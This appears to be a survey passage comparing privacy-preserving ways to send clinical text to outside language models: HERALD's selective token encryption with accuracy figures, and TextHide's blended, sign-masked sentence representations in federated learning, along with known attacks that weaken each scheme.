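*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of producing the code words. A hospital encrypts text with a secret key before sending it to an outside company's model. It can encrypt every token or, in a variant called HERALD, only the sensitive ones. HERALD finds these with a program that recognises medical terms and names, and it also selects important nouns and numbers. Before encryption, it reduces the selected words to a base form, so that "tumour" and "tumours" share one code word. It also puts markers around each encrypted token.

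Four of the methods, in outline, work like this:

- *AES in ECB mode* is the simple block-by-block use of AES, so equal tokens give equal results.
- *AES in SIV mode* derives its starting value from the token itself. Equal tokens still match, and the key holder can also detect tampering.
- *Format-preserving encryption* produces a code word of the same length from an ordinary set of characters. For example, "fever" might become "4;cbP".
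- *Hashing* turns a token into a fixed code without any key. Standard hashes such as SHA-256 give unrelated codes for similar words, while *fuzzy hashing* gives similar codes.

The accuracies below are for ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, when sorting abstracts into five disease categories. It reached 62.54% on unencrypted text.

| Method | Every token encrypted | Only sensitive tokens encrypted | What someone without a key can learn |
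|---|---|---|---|
| AES, ECB mode | 46.32% | 57.20% | Which tokens match, and matching blocks within long tokens |
| AES, SIV mode | 46.56% | 56.89% | Which tokens match, and their lengths |
| Format-preserving encryption | 49.21% | 58.41% | Which tokens match, and their lengths |
| Fuzzy hashing | 49.44% | 58.21% | Which tokens are similar, and any token they can guess |
| MD5 hash | 47.35% | 57.69% | Any token they can guess |
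| SHA-256 hash | 40.77% | 49.76% | Any token they can guess |

Most differences between methods are small. SHA-256 does worst, probably because its codes are long. The model's tokeniser breaks long codes into many meaningless pieces. With markers, a typical SHA-256 code is about nine times the length of the original word, compared with 1.5 times for format-preserving encryption.

Consistent replacement reduces accuracy more here than the theory might suggest, because ClinicalBERT has already learned what ordinary words mean, and 11,550 training abstracts are too few for it to learn a new vocabulary equally well.

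Question answering suffers even more when every token is encrypted. On medical exam questions with four options, the best model, Llama-3-Med42-8B, scored 76.51% on plain text. With format-preserving encryption of only the sensitive tokens, it scored 68.25% if the answer options stayed readable and 57.65% if they didn't. When every token was encrypted, including the options, it scored 38.59%.

The most important difference for security is whether the method uses a key. Without a key, an attacker can hash every word in a medical dictionary and compare the results with the hashed tokens. At the speed Sheth and colleagues measured for SHA-256, hashing 100,000 words takes about a tenth of a second. MD5 and SHA-1 have well-known weaknesses that SHA-256 lacks, but these hardly matter for single words, because guessing works against all three. The keyed methods prevent such guessing, but ECB and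 SIV both reveal which tokens match, so they remain open to frequency analysis. SIV therefore has only a modest advantage over ECB when each message is a single word.

Encrypting only the sensitive tokens leaves the surrounding text readable to an attacker too. In "The patient's HIV test came back positive", hiding "HIV" still leaves a short list of likely diseases. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this risk, along with that of frequency analysis. They tested whether an encrypted token's embedding lies unusually close to the original word's, and found matches at about the rate expected by chance. But they tested tokens in isolation, which doesn't measure what an attacker could infer from thousands of medical records.

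A hospital that can't accept these leaks could fine-tune with homomorphic encryption, at far greater computational cost.

### TextHide: mixing sentences after the model has read them

*TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same researchers as InstaHide, applies InstaHide's idea to text. Words can't be blended like pixels, so TextHide blends the numbers that a language model calculates from whole sentences.

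Its setting is federated learning, with several hospitals that send only weight updates to a central server. Someone who intercepts the updates may be able to reconstruct the text behind them. To prevent this, each hospital does the following during training:

1. Run each sentence through BERT, a pretrained language model, which represents it as 768 numbers.
2. Blend that representation with those of other sentences, usually three, using random weights. Blend the labels in the same way.
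3. Choose a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, called a mask, from a fixed pool, and multiply the blend by it.
4. Train a small classifier on the result, and send the updates for both the classifier and BERT to the server.

For example, if two sentences have the representations (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, −0.6), and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the blend is (0.45, 0.10, 0.10). A mask of (−, +, −) turns it into (−0.45, 0.10, −0.10).

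InstaHide draws new signs for every picture, but TextHide normally picks each mask from a pool of 256. A larger pool is more secure, but it makes training harder because the classifier has to work with every mask.

TextHide lowered the average score across eight standard language tasks by 1.9 points. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 92.4% to 91.7%. On the smallest dataset, which has 2,500 examples of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 65.2%, even with a pool of 16 masks. Blending in sentences from a public collection is meant to be more secure, but it lowered the average by another 2.5 points.

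Huang and colleagues tested the protection by searching for the original sentence whose representation was closest to the hidden one. On one dataset, the search succeeded 99.3% of the time without protection, 11.1% with blending alone, and never with both blending and masks. They also tried to reconstruct inputs from the weight updates. This worked in 82% of attempts without protection and in none when they blended at least two inputs and applied a mask, though they adapted that test from an attack on images.

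The search test is weak evidence, because random signs make any two representations look unrelated under a simple comparison. An attacker can cancel the signs by taking absolute values, which was the first step in breaking InstaHide. With only 256 masks, many hidden representations share a mask, and an attacker who can group those that do can compare them directly. In *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, Xie and Hong (2021) recovered private training data from TextHide on two sentence-classification datasets.

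TextHide's theoretical support is also limited. The TextHide paper compares undoing the blend to a known mathematical problem, but it cites evidence only that this problem is hard in the worst case, so typical blends could be easier to undo.

Even if TextHide had not been broken, it would do little to prevent unauthorised training. The server and every participant receive the shared model, so the hospitals have to trust all of them not to use it for anything else.
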